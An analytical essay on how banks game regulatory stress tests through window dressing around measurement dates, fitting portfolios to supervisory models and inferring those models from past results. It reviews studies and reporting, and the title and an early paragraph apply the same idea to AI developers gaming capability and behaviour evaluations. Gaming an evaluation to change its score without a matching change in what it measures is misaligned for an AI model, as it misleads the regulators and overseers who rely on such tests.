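# How banks manage to the stress test, and how AI developers could game evaluations

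## How a bank stress test produces its result, and where a bank can influence it

In a bank stress test, a supervisor estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a hypothetical severe recession. The United States first tested its largest banks in 2009, when investors had stopped trusting what the banks said about their own losses. Ten of the 19 institutions tested had to raise new capital, $75 billion in all, and nine of the ten raised it from private investors within six months. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) gives an insider's account of this history. Michael Barr, now a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was at the Treasury at the time. The test became annual for the biggest banks, and since 2020 its result has determined part of the capital they must hold. A weak result now costs a bank money, so the bank has a reason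 to try to improve its result as well as reduce its risk.

AI developers face a similar kind of structured test, called an evaluation, which measures what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Evaluators might, for example, give the model a series of hacking problems and count how many it solves, or place it in a simulated office and record whether it breaks its instructions. When a regulator specifies such a test and makes something depend on the score, the developer is in roughly the same position as the bank.

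### From a balance sheet to a ratio

In bank regulation, capital is roughly shareholders' equity, which absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything. The most loss-absorbing kind is common equity tier 1 (CET1). Supervisors look at the CET1 ratio, which is CET1 divided by the bank's risk-weighted assets. Risk-weighted assets are the sum of the bank's assets after each is multiplied by a weight for how risky regulators consider it. US weights include 0% for Treasury securities, 50% for most mortgages and 100% for most corporate loans, according to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026). A bank with $100bn of each would have $300bn of assets and $150bn of risk-weighted assets.

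The US test starts from a bank's balance sheet on a single day, called the jump-off date. For the 2026 test this was December 31, 2025. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed moving the date to September 30, among other rule changes. For banks with large trading books, the Federal Reserve also applies a set of sudden price moves, called the global market shock, to the positions they held on a separate date that changes from year to year. For the 2026 test that date was October 17, 2025, and the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) acknowledges that trading losses could have been different on another date.

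The next part of the test is the scenario, a hypothetical path of unemployment, prices and interest rates. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall 30%, commercial property prices fall 39% and share prices fall 58% (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Supervisory models then turn the scenario and the bank's data into projected losses and income. The Federal Reserve has 21 of these models. Some estimate losses on loans, others losses on securities and trading positions, and others revenue and expenses. The rest combine these estimates and account for taxes and regulatory deductions. Together, the models project each bank's capital ratios over nine quarters. In the 2026 test, the 32 banks had a combined projected income of $719bn after running costs. Subtracting $634.7bn of provisions for bad loans, $37.1bn of trading and counterparty losses and $46bn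 of other losses left a pre-tax profit of $1.2bn.

The banks roughly broke even over the nine quarters, but their combined CET1 ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2% in the fourth quarter before recovering to 12.7%. The test result depends on that low point, which occurs because the losses come earlier than the income (the Federal Reserve books all the losses from the market shock in the first quarter).

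The Federal Reserve assumes that the bank's balance sheet stays constant throughout the projection, so that no bank can "shrink to health" by promising to cut its lending in a recession. As a side effect, the models treat whatever the bank owned on one day as something it will own for more than two years.

### Who runs the models

The US stress test is top-down, meaning that the supervisor runs its own models on data that the banks report (Federal Reserve, 2026). The larger banks must also run their own stress tests, but those do not set their capital requirements. The European Union uses a constrained bottom-up test, in which each bank projects its losses with its own models but follows a common methodology published by the European Banking Authority, the EU agency that coordinates the exercise. Supervisors challenge projections that look too favorable. A European bank can use knowledge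 of its portfolio that no supervisor has, but it can also influence the result through its own projections. A US bank that wants a better result has to anticipate how the supervisor's models will treat the data it reports.

### From the ratio to a capital requirement

The US result takes effect through the stress capital buffer, which the Federal Reserve's *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020) introduced in place of a fixed buffer of 2.5%. The old figure survives as a floor:

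Stress capital buffer = the larger of (a) 2.5% and (b) the fall from the starting to the lowest projected CET1 ratio, plus planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets

The formula takes the dividends the bank plans to pay on its common stock in the fourth through seventh quarters of the horizon and divides them by projected risk-weighted assets in the quarter when the ratio is lowest. It was still in force in October 2026, when the Levy Economics Institute restated it, but from 2028 the Federal Reserve will average each bank's two latest test results.

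A bank's full CET1 requirement is a minimum of 4.5%, plus this buffer, plus a surcharge for the eight US banks that regulators class as globally important. A bank that falls below the total stays open but faces automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses, which tighten as its ratio falls toward the minimum. In the bottom quarter of the buffer, it cannot distribute anything without the Federal Reserve's permission.

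### A worked example

A hypothetical bank has $60bn of CET1 capital and $500bn of risk-weighted assets, so its CET1 ratio is 12%. Under stress it loses $15bn, which reduces its capital to $45bn and its ratio to 9%. Of that loss, $1.5bn comes from $5bn of shares it holds, which the test marks down by 30%. The bank plans to pay $2.5bn of dividends.

Now let the bank sell those shares just before the date on which the test reads the position, and buy them back just after. (For shares in a large trading book, that is the date of the market shock; for most other holdings it is the jump-off date.)

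| | Shares on the books | Shares off the books that day |
|---|---|---|
| CET1 capital at the start | $60bn | $60bn |
| Projected loss | $15bn | $13.5bn |
| CET1 capital at the low point | $45bn | $46.5bn |
| Lowest CET1 ratio | 9.0% | 9.3% |
| Fall in the ratio | 3.0 points | 2.7 points |
| Planned dividends | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stress capital buffer | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Capital needed to fill the buffer | $17.5bn | $16bn |

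The table keeps risk-weighted assets at $500bn. If the shares had a risk weight of 100% and the bank held the sale proceeds in cash, risk-weighted assets on the day would be $495bn, but the fall in the ratio would still round to 2.7 points.

Removing the $1.5bn loss from the test frees the same amount of equity, which the bank can pay out to shareholders or use to support more lending. But the bank holds the shares again, so a real 30% fall in the market would still cost it $1.5bn. If shareholders want a return of 10% a year, a year with $1.5bn less equity is worth less than $150m to the bank, because it has to pay for other funding to replace the equity. The cost of two large trades reduces the gain further. Under the 2026 scenario, in which share prices fall 58%, the same maneuver would remove $2.9bn of projected loss.

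Not every bank would gain this much, because the buffer cannot fall below 2.5%. PNC's ratio fell by only 0.3 points in the 2026 test, from 10.6% to 10.3%. Unless it planned dividends above 2.2% of risk-weighted assets, the formula would set its buffer at the 2.5% floor, and reducing its projected losses would not lower its required capital. Goldman Sachs's ratio fell from 14.3% to 11.4%, a drop that exceeds the floor even before dividends are added. On the published figures, nine of the 32 banks, including Goldman Sachs, exceeded the floor before dividends. The 2026 results changed no bank's requirement, because the Federal Reserve had voted in February to keep existing buffers in place until 2027 while it considered public comments on its models.

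### Where the bank has influence

Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?*, a blog essay written when the Federal Reserve disclosed much less than it does now, breaks a stress test down into timing, scenarios and models. It says a bank that wanted to lower its capital needs would forecast the scenario, reverse-engineer the models and arrange its balance sheet for the reporting day. The essay assumes that pressure to raise the return on equity will make banks do this. That argument rests on incentives, and it would take data to show whether banks really adjust their balance sheets around the reporting day.

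The simplest way for a bank to influence its result is to prepare for the date on which its positions are measured, as the example shows. A bank knows a year-end jump-off date long in advance, but a market-shock date that changes is harder to prepare for.

A bank can also fit its portfolio to the model, and it need not reverse the changes afterwards. In 2026 the Federal Reserve projected losses of 17.1% on credit-card loans and 1.5% on first mortgages. At those average rates, moving $10bn from cards to mortgages would cut a bank's projected loan losses by about $1.6bn, though the bank would also give up the higher interest that cards bring in. If the two loss rates are about right, the bank has become safer by about that much. If the particular mortgages it bought would actually lose 6%, it has reduced its projected losses by much more than its risk. Such gaps can arise because the Federal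 Reserve deliberately keeps its models simple and comparable across banks, and accepts that they will miss features of individual firms.

A bank can also influence the result through the data it supplies, since even a top-down test uses the banks' own reports, and some of what they report is judgment. One of the models projects the loss a bank would take if its largest counterparty (the party on the other side of its trades) defaulted. For 2026 the Federal Reserve removed highly rated governments from the list of possible counterparties, and it identifies them by the banks' internal ratings. Where the banks disagree, it uses the median rating (Federal Reserve, 2026), so one bank's rating has little effect alone. The 2025 proposals would also make the revenue projections rely more on the banks' own forecasts of fees and other noninterest income. This is in tension with the Federal Reserve's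 stated principle that its projections should be independent of the banks' own.

The dividend term also comes from the bank's own plan, and since 2020 a bank that meets its requirements has not needed approval to pay out more than it planned. In the EU test, the bank does far more of the work, because its own models produce the loss projections.

### Gaming and real improvement

Gaming means changing a test result without a matching change in the risk (or, for an AI model, the capability) that the test is meant to measure. Window dressing is gaming through a temporary change, made around the measurement date and reversed afterward. The one-day share sale is a clear example. If the bank had sold the shares permanently, every figure in the table would be the same, but the bank really would lose $1.5bn less in a crash. An observer would need to see the balance sheet on other days to tell the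 temporary sale from a permanent one.

Lasting reductions in risk are a large part of what supervisors want from a stress test, along with more capital. Barr points out that large US banks have raised their common equity ratios from roughly 5% to 12% or more since the financial crisis, that they measure and manage their risks better, and that the stress test contributed directly to both. How much it contributed is hard to isolate, because regulators also introduced a new CET1 minimum, a conservation buffer and a surcharge for the largest banks over the same period.

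Other cases fall in between. In the late 2010s some banks bought what Barr calls macro hedges, short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession much like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and for some banks they cut projected losses by billions of dollars. Barr counts this as gaming, because keeping the hedges in place would have become prohibitively expensive once a downturn began. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. Barr's judgment seems mostly right, but a hedge in force when a crash arrives does pay out, so these banks had bought some protection, though only for a short time and against one particular kind of recession. They gamed the test to the extent that it credited them with more protection than this.

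Banks can also argue with the supervisor. Morgan Stanley asked the Federal Reserve to reconsider its buffer in 2025 and won a recalculation, and two of the model changes for 2026 are consistent with that decision. One of them lowered the share of a loan that the model counts as lost when certain borrowers default to a constant 50%, based on evidence from past recoveries. If the old estimate was too high, a successful appeal is not gaming, because the correction brings the result closer to the bank's actual risk. A literal reading of the definition would still count it as gaming, since the decision did not change how risky Morgan Stanley was. Barr's concern is that nobody appeals the errors that favor banks, since banks have reason to contest only the estimates that are too harsh.

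Results can also change without any bank trying to change them. The combined fall in the CET1 ratio shrank from 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test to 1.6 in 2026. The Levy Economics Institute attributes this to higher projected revenue, due in key part to higher long-term interest rates. It objects that the test counts the income banks earn from high rates but misses much of the loss in value those rates cause in the bonds banks hold. The Federal Reserve also cites stronger net interest income as a reason for the smaller fall in 2026, a year in which its projected loan losses rose. A bank's better result over this period is therefore weak evidence that the bank did anything, honest or not, to improve it.

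## Balance sheets changed around the test date

In May 2019 a whistleblower sent Risk.net, a trade publication on financial risk, a screenshot of a memo about a trade much like the share sale in the worked example. The memo dated from May 2018, when a large US bank proposed to swap assets temporarily with a European bank. Risk.net described the trade in *How banks game stress tests* and discussed the wider practice in *In stress-test window-dressing, timing is everything*.

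### A swap between two banks

The US bank offered to swap shares for bonds, which it called an "upgrade trade". The two banks would use a triparty agent, a third firm that holds the securities, values them and moves them between the parties. Before the Federal Reserve's measurement date, the US bank would send the shares to the European bank and receive bonds of similar value. On that date, the US bank's trading book would contain the bonds, which normally lose much less value than shares in a market shock. Afterward, the banks would reverse the swap. The US bank would pay the European bank for holding the shares.

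Such a swap reduces the projected loss only if it passes the price risk to the European bank, for instance through a sale and a later repurchase at the market price on that date. In a standard repurchase agreement (repo), one party sells securities and commits to buy them back at a fixed price, so the seller still bears any fall in their value. A bank that swaps its shares for cash or bonds on those terms is as exposed to a crash as before, and the test should still project a loss on the shares. Staff at the European bank wrote that the trade could help with "liquidity needs during stress-test periods", which is consistent with either kind of swap. Risk.net's reporters took it as an attempt to get risky assets out of the trading book.

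Risk.net reports that exchanging shares for bonds in the repo market becomes more expensive each year going into the fourth quarter, by as much as 20 basis points (0.2 percentage points). On the $5bn of shares in the earlier example, an extra 0.2% a year comes to about $4m over the five months from October to February, roughly the period from which the Federal Reserve by then chose its market-shock date. The bank would also pay the ordinary price of the swap and give up whatever it earns on the shares. Still, the seasonal premium is small compared with the benefit of needing $1.5bn less equity, which could be worth up to $150m a year.

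Some traders blame the seasonal price rise on banks refusing to take on shares ahead of the US stress test. Others suspect that banks are swapping shares out. Either would push up the price, but so would banks' general reluctance to expand their balance sheets near the end of the year, which has causes unrelated to stress tests. The price pattern alone is therefore weak evidence that banks are adjusting to the test.

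The trade also needs a bank willing to hold the shares. The EU test is held only every second year, and at the time it used balance sheets from December 31, so a European bank could usually hold extra shares without hurting its own result. Staff at the European bank saw a "mutual benefit" in this. Risk.net suggested that European banks might charge less if they expected US banks to do the same for them before the next EU test. The risk would then stay in the banking system, with each bank holding it when the other's balance sheet is measured.

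The anonymous screenshot describes a proposed trade involving one pair of banks, so it can't show whether the trade was completed or how common the practice was. Several current and former bankers and regulators told Risk.net that some window dressing had always gone on around the tests, but finding out how much requires data on many banks.

### Capital ratios before the 2021 and 2023 EU tests

In *Gaming the Test?*, Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj (2025) used confidential supervisory data to study how banks prepared for two EU-wide stress tests. All three worked at the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area. The figures below come from a March 2025 draft and June 2025 slides. The ECB published the work that August as Cuzzola, Barbieri and Hałaj (2025). The published abstract repeats the main findings but gives no numbers, so the final estimates may differ.

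Banks had seven or eight weeks to prepare for each test after learning its rules. The European Banking Authority published its methodology on November 13, 2020 for the 2021 test and on November 4, 2022 for the 2023 test, and each test started from the balance sheet on the following December 31. The detailed scenario wasn't published until the end of January, so before December 31 banks had to guess it from past tests and from what supervisors had told the industry in consultations.

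The sample contains 79 tested banks for 2021 and 95 for 2023. The authors paired each of them with one smaller, untested bank, chosen from about 1,500 candidates for its similarity in size, business model, riskiness, capital and location. They then used a difference-in-differences estimator, which in its basic form works like this:

Effect on a tested bank = (change in its ratio since a base quarter) − (average change at the untested banks since the same quarter)

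Averaging over the tested banks gives the effect of the test in each quarter. The study uses a version of this method that de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille published in 2024. It compares banks only with others in the same country, and it first removes the part of each change predicted by other observed characteristics, such as total assets and profitability. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that after these adjustments the two groups would have moved together without the test.

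The paper first dated the test's effect on banks from its launch in the first quarter of the year. With that start date, the parallel-trends check failed badly (p = 0.0002), because the tested banks' CET1 ratios had already jumped between September and December. When the start was moved back to December, the check passed, though not comfortably (p = 0.08), and the paper estimates that the coming test raised CET1 ratios by 0.2 percentage points in the last quarter of the previous year.

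They interpret the jump as anticipation, which fits the timing, since December 31 is the date that counts. But they chose their starting quarter partly because it made the check pass, and researchers ordinarily take a failed check as a warning that the two groups were on different paths for some other reason. The 0.2 points would be thin evidence on their own.

Comparing tested banks with each other gives stronger evidence. The 25% of banks that lost the most capital in the test had raised their CET1 ratios by about 2 percentage points over the two preceding quarters, while the 25% that lost the least had made no statistically significant change.

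The banks that prepared most did worst. The paper's most persuasive explanation is that weak banks know they are weak and so prepare more. Of the 23 banks in the bottom group in 2018, nine were there again in 2021, and six of the 12 in the bottom group in 2021 were there again in 2023. Banks that had done badly in the *previous* test also raised their ratios by up to 2 points before the next one. This comparison is more convincing than the one with results in the same test, because the preparations cannot have influenced a result that was already known. The low scores show that window dressing failed to hide these banks' weakness, although nobody can observe what they would have scored without it.

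The banks raised their CET1 ratios by reducing the denominator, risk-weighted assets. Their CET1 capital did not change significantly, while their risk-weighted assets fell by 5% according to the draft's main text and by 5% to 10% according to a note under one of its charts. The larger figure fits better with the rise in the ratio, because at the sample's average ratio of 18%, a 5% cut in risk-weighted assets adds slightly less than 1 percentage point and a 10% cut adds 2. A bank can make such a cut by selling risky assets, taking more collateral or buying credit protection, and the draft does not identify which of these the banks did.

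A higher starting ratio does not guarantee a better test result. Suppose the bank in the worked example cuts its risk-weighted assets from $500bn to $475bn by disposing of assets on which the test projects no loss. Its starting ratio rises from 12% to 12.6%, and its lowest ratio rises from 9% to 9.5%. But the fall from one to the other grows from 3.0 to 3.2 points, because the same $15bn loss is divided by a smaller amount of risk-weighted assets. To reduce the fall, a bank has to remove assets with large projected losses. Barbieri and colleagues measured the starting position and did not estimate how much the preparations improved any bank's result.

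The increase in the ratio had largely reversed before the tests were over. It lasted somewhat longer around the 2021 test, while in 2023 the increase was more concentrated in the final quarter and reversed faster. This reversal is the main reason to call the behavior window dressing.

The weakest point in the design is the comparison group. Banks take part in the EU test largely because they are big, so most have no untested counterpart of similar size. Even after matching, the typical tested bank had assets of a little over €100bn, while its match had €5bn or €6bn. The standardized difference in size between the matched groups was above 2, and statisticians prefer it to be below about 0.25. The tested banks also relied less on deposits and had lower risk weights on average, though the two groups had nearly the same CET1 ratio.

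Controlling for size helps only if the relationship between size and behavior is the same at €5bn as at €100bn, and it may not be. Large banks have trading desks that can sell or hedge positions within days, and other rules give them a reason to shrink their balance sheets in December. Any habit that only large banks have would appear in the estimate as an effect of the test. The authors acknowledge that they could not separate the test's effect from that of a shock that hit only the tested banks at exactly the same time, though they think they can rule out such a shock for these years.

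The size gap is less of a problem for the comparison between low and high scorers, because both groups are tested banks. A general habit of large banks would not explain why only those with reason to fear the test raised their ratios so sharply. The 2-point figure is therefore better evidence than the 0.2-point average that the test changed behavior, but the size of the effect is less certain because the figure rests on only a quarter of the sample.

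Barbieri and colleagues cite an earlier study of bank behavior around the Federal Reserve's tests, Cornett, Minnick, Schorno and Tehranian (2020), as evidence that banks in the United States also make temporary adjustments to improve the figures they report, including their capital ratios. They also warn that studies of a stress test's effect on banks can be wrong if they ignore these adjustments. If a bank's ratio goes from 12.0% in September to 12.2% in December and back to 12.0% in March, a researcher who starts the comparison in December will conclude that the test lowered the bank's capital.

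### Risky bonds came back, risky loans did not

Researchers need data on individual holdings to see which assets left a bank's balance sheet and whether they returned. *Stressed Banks?* (Abbassi, Iyer and colleagues, 2020) uses such data from Germany, where the central bank keeps a monthly register of every bond each bank holds and a quarterly register of its larger loans.

They studied a review that the ECB carried out before it took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014. On October 23, 2013, the ECB announced that it would check the value of the assets that 130 banks, 25 of them German, held on December 31. The banks had ten weeks until that date. The timing and criteria surprised investors, and shares in leading banks fell by about 2% to 3% on the day of the announcement. This asset quality review was the starting point for a stress test in 2014.

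The study compared the reviewed German banks with the largest German banks that the ECB did not review. Many banks hold the same bond or lend to the same company, so the study could test whether reviewed banks reduced a given position more than other banks did. This rules out the explanation that the bond or borrower had become less attractive to everyone.

By December, reviewed banks had shifted their bond holdings toward those with top ratings (AA− or better) by 3.5% to 4% relative to the comparison banks. They cut their holdings of the riskiest bonds, those with long maturities and lower ratings, by 26% to 33%. They also shifted their lending toward safer companies by about 2.6%, but their riskiest loans fell by only about 3%. A bank can sell a bond in an afternoon, but it usually has to wait for a loan to mature or find a buyer who trusts its judgment of the borrower.

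The paper's estimate of the total increase in safe assets is €53.5bn, or 29% of the reviewed banks' equity. It comes from multiplying the estimated shift by the banks' whole stock of safe bonds and loans. But the shift measures safe holdings relative to risky ones, so it could partly reflect a fall in risky holdings. In the bond regression with the tightest controls, reviewed banks cut their riskier bonds by 4.3% and their safe bonds by about 0.8%, relative to the comparison banks. On those numbers, they mostly reduced risk and did not buy billions of euros of safe bonds.

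Investment funds bought the risky bonds, especially funds that already owned many bonds issued by the reviewed banks. There was no sign that banks passed bonds to funds in their own group, which would have achieved little because the ECB was reviewing whole groups. The risk moved out of the banks, but partly to investors who would lose money if those banks got into trouble. Bonds with weak ratings that were held mostly by reviewed banks became cheaper after the announcement, so the sellers presumably got less for them.

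Banks kept their safer portfolios after January 1, through the first half of 2014, while supervisors discussed the reviewed assets with them. After the review ended in July, their holdings of safe bonds fell back to roughly the level before the announcement. Banks with a trading operation (identified by membership of the exchange Eurex) ended up with fewer safe bonds than before the announcement. In their lending, reviewed banks were still favoring safer borrowers in September 2014, when the data end.

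Because of this difference, only the bond sales count as gaming. On December 31, both the bond sales and the loan reductions made the banks look less risky. But within months the banks had abandoned the bond portfolio that the ECB recorded, so it gave a misleading picture of the risk they would normally carry. This was window dressing, although the banks really were safer for most of a year, much longer than in a one-day sale. The loan book that the ECB recorded was still there nine months later, so the improvement in the loan figures matched a real reduction in risk.

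The banks may have had the same intentions for their bonds and their loans. A bank can buy risky bonds at any time, but to rebuild a risky loan book it has to wait for companies to apply, as Abbassi and colleagues point out. The data cover less than three months after the end of the review, so some of the risky lending may have returned later. Even so, a supervisor can conclude that a single-date reading is less reliable for assets that a bank can trade quickly.

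Lasting changes can also harm other people. Riskier companies that had borrowed mainly from reviewed banks did not find replacement loans. Over 2013 and 2014, their total debt was 5.1% lower than that of comparable companies, their investment 4.8% lower and their employment 3.2% lower. The 2025 version of *Stressed Banks?*, published in *Management Science*, adds that this happened even to risky companies with high productivity. Cutting loans to such companies does reduce the bank's risk, but perhaps not in a way that a supervisor would have asked for.

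### Ordinary reporting dates

Banks also change their balance sheets around reporting dates unrelated to stress tests. The ECB explained in a 2024 blog post that some banks shrink certain items before the end of a quarter and expand them again right after. It considers the leverage ratio and the framework for global systemically important banks especially vulnerable to this. The leverage ratio divides a bank's capital by its total exposures without weighting them for risk. The framework sets a capital surcharge from a score that reflects how large, complex, interconnected and international a bank is, and the score relies mainly on the bank's year-end balance sheet.

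*Window dressing of regulatory metrics* (Bassi, Behn, Grill and Waibel, 2024) used data on individual transactions to study the practice in the market for euro repos. It found that banks cut their repo business by an economically sizeable amount around reporting dates, and it linked the cuts causally to the incentives these two rules create. Repos suit the purpose because many last only a day or a few days. A bank that wants to look smaller on December 31 can let them expire and write new ones in January.

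That trade would do little to improve a bank's stress test result. Suppose the bank from the worked example, with its $60bn of capital, has $1,000bn of total exposures. If it lets $50bn of repos backed by government bonds expire, its leverage ratio rises from 6% to 6.3%, but its projected stress loss stays at about $15bn because the test projected almost no loss on those repos. If it instead sells $5bn of shares and keeps the cash, its leverage ratio stays at 6% and its projected loss falls to $13.5bn. A bank therefore has reason to shrink before an ordinary reporting date, but to move into safer assets before a stress test. The German banks did some of both, reducing their total holdings of bonds and loans as well as the proportion that was risky.

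Banks that change their holdings for the stress test, rather than for the end of the year, should do so only in years when a test follows. Abbassi and colleagues found no significant shift toward safe assets at the end of 2012 or 2014, when no review was coming, but found one at the end of 2015, the starting date for the 2016 stress test. They also repeated the main analysis on banks within €10bn of the €30bn threshold above which the ECB reviewed German banks, and found somewhat larger effects. Their comparison is therefore much less exposed to the size problem that affects the EU-wide estimates, and it provides the best evidence that the approaching test caused the shift.

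For the EU-wide tests, it is harder to separate the effect of the test from routine year-end adjustment. Barbieri and colleagues state in their June slides that the rise in capital ratios goes beyond such adjustment, but their March draft contains no estimate for December 2021, a year-end between the two tests. Their claim has some support because letting repos expire barely changes risk-weighted assets, so reducing repos to improve the leverage ratio could not easily add 2 percentage points to a CET1 ratio.

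The tested banks' liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's liquid assets with the cash it might have to pay out over 30 days, also fell by 30% before the tests. This result is harder to attribute to the test. The paper suggests that banks gave up spare liquidity to improve their capital ratios, which they had room to do because their liquidity ratios averaged above 200% and the requirement was 100%. But swapping risky assets for top-rated government bonds would normally raise the liquidity ratio. Some of the fall may be ordinary year-end behavior that the comparison with much smaller banks did not remove.

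Researchers can't compare years with and without a test for the largest US banks, because these banks take the test every year and a year-end jump-off date is always also an ordinary reporting date. Evidence about them has to come from the kinds of assets they shed in December, or from their trading positions around a market-shock date at another time of year.

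## Portfolios shaped to the supervisor's model

A bank that knows where the supervisor's model is wrong can improve its result without timing any trades. Suppose it holds two $50bn pools of loans, each of which would lose 6% in a real crisis. The supervisor's model projects losses of 4% on the first pool and 8% on the second. The errors cancel out, so the total projected loss of $6bn is correct. The bank then lets $20bn of the second pool run off and lends the money to borrowers like those in the first pool.

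| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First pool (model: 4%) | $50bn | $70bn |
| Second pool (model: 8%) | $50bn | $30bn |
| Projected loss | $6bn | $5.2bn |
| Loss in a real crisis | $6bn | $6bn |

The projected loss falls by $0.8bn and the real loss stays the same. If the two pools have the same risk weight and the bank's stress capital buffer is above the 2.5% floor, the bank now needs $0.8bn less capital.

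Comparing the balance sheet on different days can expose a swap around the test date, but not a lasting change like this one. To detect that, an observer would have to know the true loss rates, which nobody learns until a crisis. A bank can game the test without its managers knowing those rates or intending to game it. If head office charges each lending desk for the capital its loans tie up, the first kind of loan will look more profitable and the desks will make more of it.

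### How a bank learns a model it has not seen

In the years that most of the research covers, the Federal Reserve published only outlines of its models. But each bank knew which loans it had reported and what loss the Federal Reserve had projected on them. In the example, say the first year's test projects a loss of $6bn on $50bn of each pool. By the next year the bank holds $60bn and $40bn, and the test projects $5.6bn. With *a* and *b* as the two hidden loss rates:

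50*a* + 50*b* = 6

60*a* + 40*b* = 5.6

Only *a* = 4% and *b* = 8% fit both results. The calculation assumes that the model and scenario stayed the same and that the model applies one fixed rate to each pool. It also gets harder with more pools, since a bank with 20 pools would need 20 different results.

The Federal Reserve published its projected loss rates for each bank's mortgages, credit cards, corporate loans and other broad types of loan, so banks had to infer only the finer distinctions, such as how the model treated one industry compared with another. Bräuning and Fillat (2020), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, tried to infer these for corporate loans in *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Bank Lending*. They used the losses projected in five rounds of tests to estimate how much each extra dollar lent in a given credit rating, industry or region added to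 projected losses. Loans rated below investment grade added more than safer ones. Loans to manufacturing and information companies added a lot, while loans to utilities added no measurable amount.

A single bank could not have done this from its own results, because five tests give it only five observations. Bräuning and Fillat pooled the confidential portfolios of all the tested banks and assumed that each bank knew its rivals' portfolios too. That assumption is generous, though they relay a claim that banks hire consultants and compliance specialists, some of them former Federal Reserve staff, to learn about the model and other banks' holdings.

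Banks also ran the Federal Reserve's scenario through their own models and published the results. By comparing the two sets of results, a bank can see where it disagrees with the supervisor. Gutierrez Gallardo, Schuermann and Duane (2016) compiled both sets for 18 large banks in *Stress testing convergence*. All three had worked at Oliver Wyman, a consultancy, and Schuermann had earlier helped run the tests at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

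| Projected loss rate | Federal Reserve, 2013 | Banks, 2013 | Federal Reserve, 2015 | Banks, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All loans | 7.5% | 5.3% | 6.0% | 4.6% |
| First mortgages | 6.6% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Corporate loans | 6.9% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Commercial property | 8.0% | 4.4% | 8.5% | 4.0% |
| Credit cards | 16.7% | 15.3% | 13.2% | 13.7% |

A bank that trusted its own models in 2015 would have concluded that the test penalized commercial property far too much and credit cards slightly too little. Moving from property into cards could have gamed the test only if the bank's own loss estimates were about right. Gutierrez Gallardo and colleagues leave open whether the Federal Reserve was deliberately harsh or the banks' models were too optimistic.

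### How predictable the results became

A bank can learn little from past stress test results if projected losses vary widely from year to year. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, a paper for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) compared the projected losses of the 18 banks that took part in the 2012, 2013 and 2014 tests. Across banks and loan types, the correlation between projected dollar losses in consecutive tests was 0.96 for 2012–13 and 0.99 for 2013–14.

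Much of that reflects size. A bank with a huge credit-card business one year still has it the next, and it will have large projected card losses in both. Loss rates, which divide the loss by the amount lent, remove this effect, and their correlations are lower:

| Correlation of projected loss rates | 2012–13 | 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Junior mortgages | 0.10 | 0.41 |
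| Corporate loans | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Commercial property | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Credit cards | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Other consumer loans | 0.80 | 0.99 |

By 2014 a bank could use its previous result to predict almost exactly how its card loans would rank against other banks', but the ranking of its corporate loans was much harder to predict this way. Every correlation rose between the two periods, though this trend rests on only 18 banks and two comparisons. Glasserman and Tangirala also tried to forecast loss rates from banks' actual loan losses, share returns and share-price volatility, but none of these added much to the previous year's result.

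A bank also has to guess the next scenario, but this mattered less than the complexity of the scenarios suggests. In 2014 the Federal Reserve published results for two different recessions, and each bank's losses in the harsher one were close to a scaled-up version of its losses in the milder one. Bank of America's were a little over 25% higher across its loan types. On average, a straight line relating a bank's loss rates in the two recessions explained 96% of the variation. Each scenario had 28 economic variables over nine quarters, so one recession could have hurt mortgages most and the other corporate loans. Glasserman and Tangirala found the pattern puzzling and thought it came from the testing process, because real portfolios should respond to shocks in more complicated ways. If the test penalized one kind of loan less than another in one of these recessions, it would probably do the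 same in the other.

From 2020 the regular test used only one stress scenario, according to Risk.net's *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, so nobody could repeat the comparison on later results. Feldberg (2024) warned in testimony to Congress that the tests might have become too predictable after years of changes and growing disclosure.

Predictable results make gaming easier, but they are poor evidence that a bank gamed the test. If a bank's loans, the scenario and the models all change slowly, its results will too. Glasserman and Tangirala give this explanation, along with banks' incentive to avoid assets with high capital requirements.

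The same caution applies to the convergence between the banks' projections and the Federal Reserve's. The gap in the overall loss rate narrowed from 2.2 percentage points in 2013 to 1.4 in 2015 because both sets of projections fell and the Federal Reserve's fell faster, especially for first mortgages. The gap widened for commercial property. Gutierrez Gallardo and colleagues took the overall narrowing as a sign that the banks' models were adapting to the supervisor's, but the banks' projections had started lower, so adapting should have raised them. The three consultants think projected losses most likely fell because the loans had improved since the financial crisis, as lenders became stricter.

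Some banks did act as if they could anticipate their results. In the 2015 test, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley ended up on average 0.2 percentage points above the required minimum for one of their capital ratios. Banks leave so little room only if they expect few surprises or if being wrong would do them little harm. At the time it did little harm, because a bank that had planned to pay out too much could see the Federal Reserve's numbers and submit a smaller plan. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan all did this in 2015.

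### Gaming or a retreat from risk

To find out whether the stress test changed banks' lending, Bräuning and Fillat compared loans that different banks made to the same company at the same time. A fall in the company's demand for credit would affect all its lenders, so it could not explain why one bank cut back more than another.

The tenth of banks with the largest projected fall in capital afterward reduced their lending by 5.7% relative to other banks. Among the quarter of banks with the largest projected falls, the overall cut was too small to distinguish from zero, but these banks shifted away from the loans that had hurt their results. They cut loans in the heavily penalized credit ratings by 4.6 percentage points more than their other loans, and loans in the heavily penalized industries by 5.1 points more, though the evidence for industries is statistically weaker. *The Impact of Regulatory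 Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2025) adds that the shift appears even among assets that count equally toward ordinary capital requirements, so it is unlikely that the banks were just responding to risk weights.

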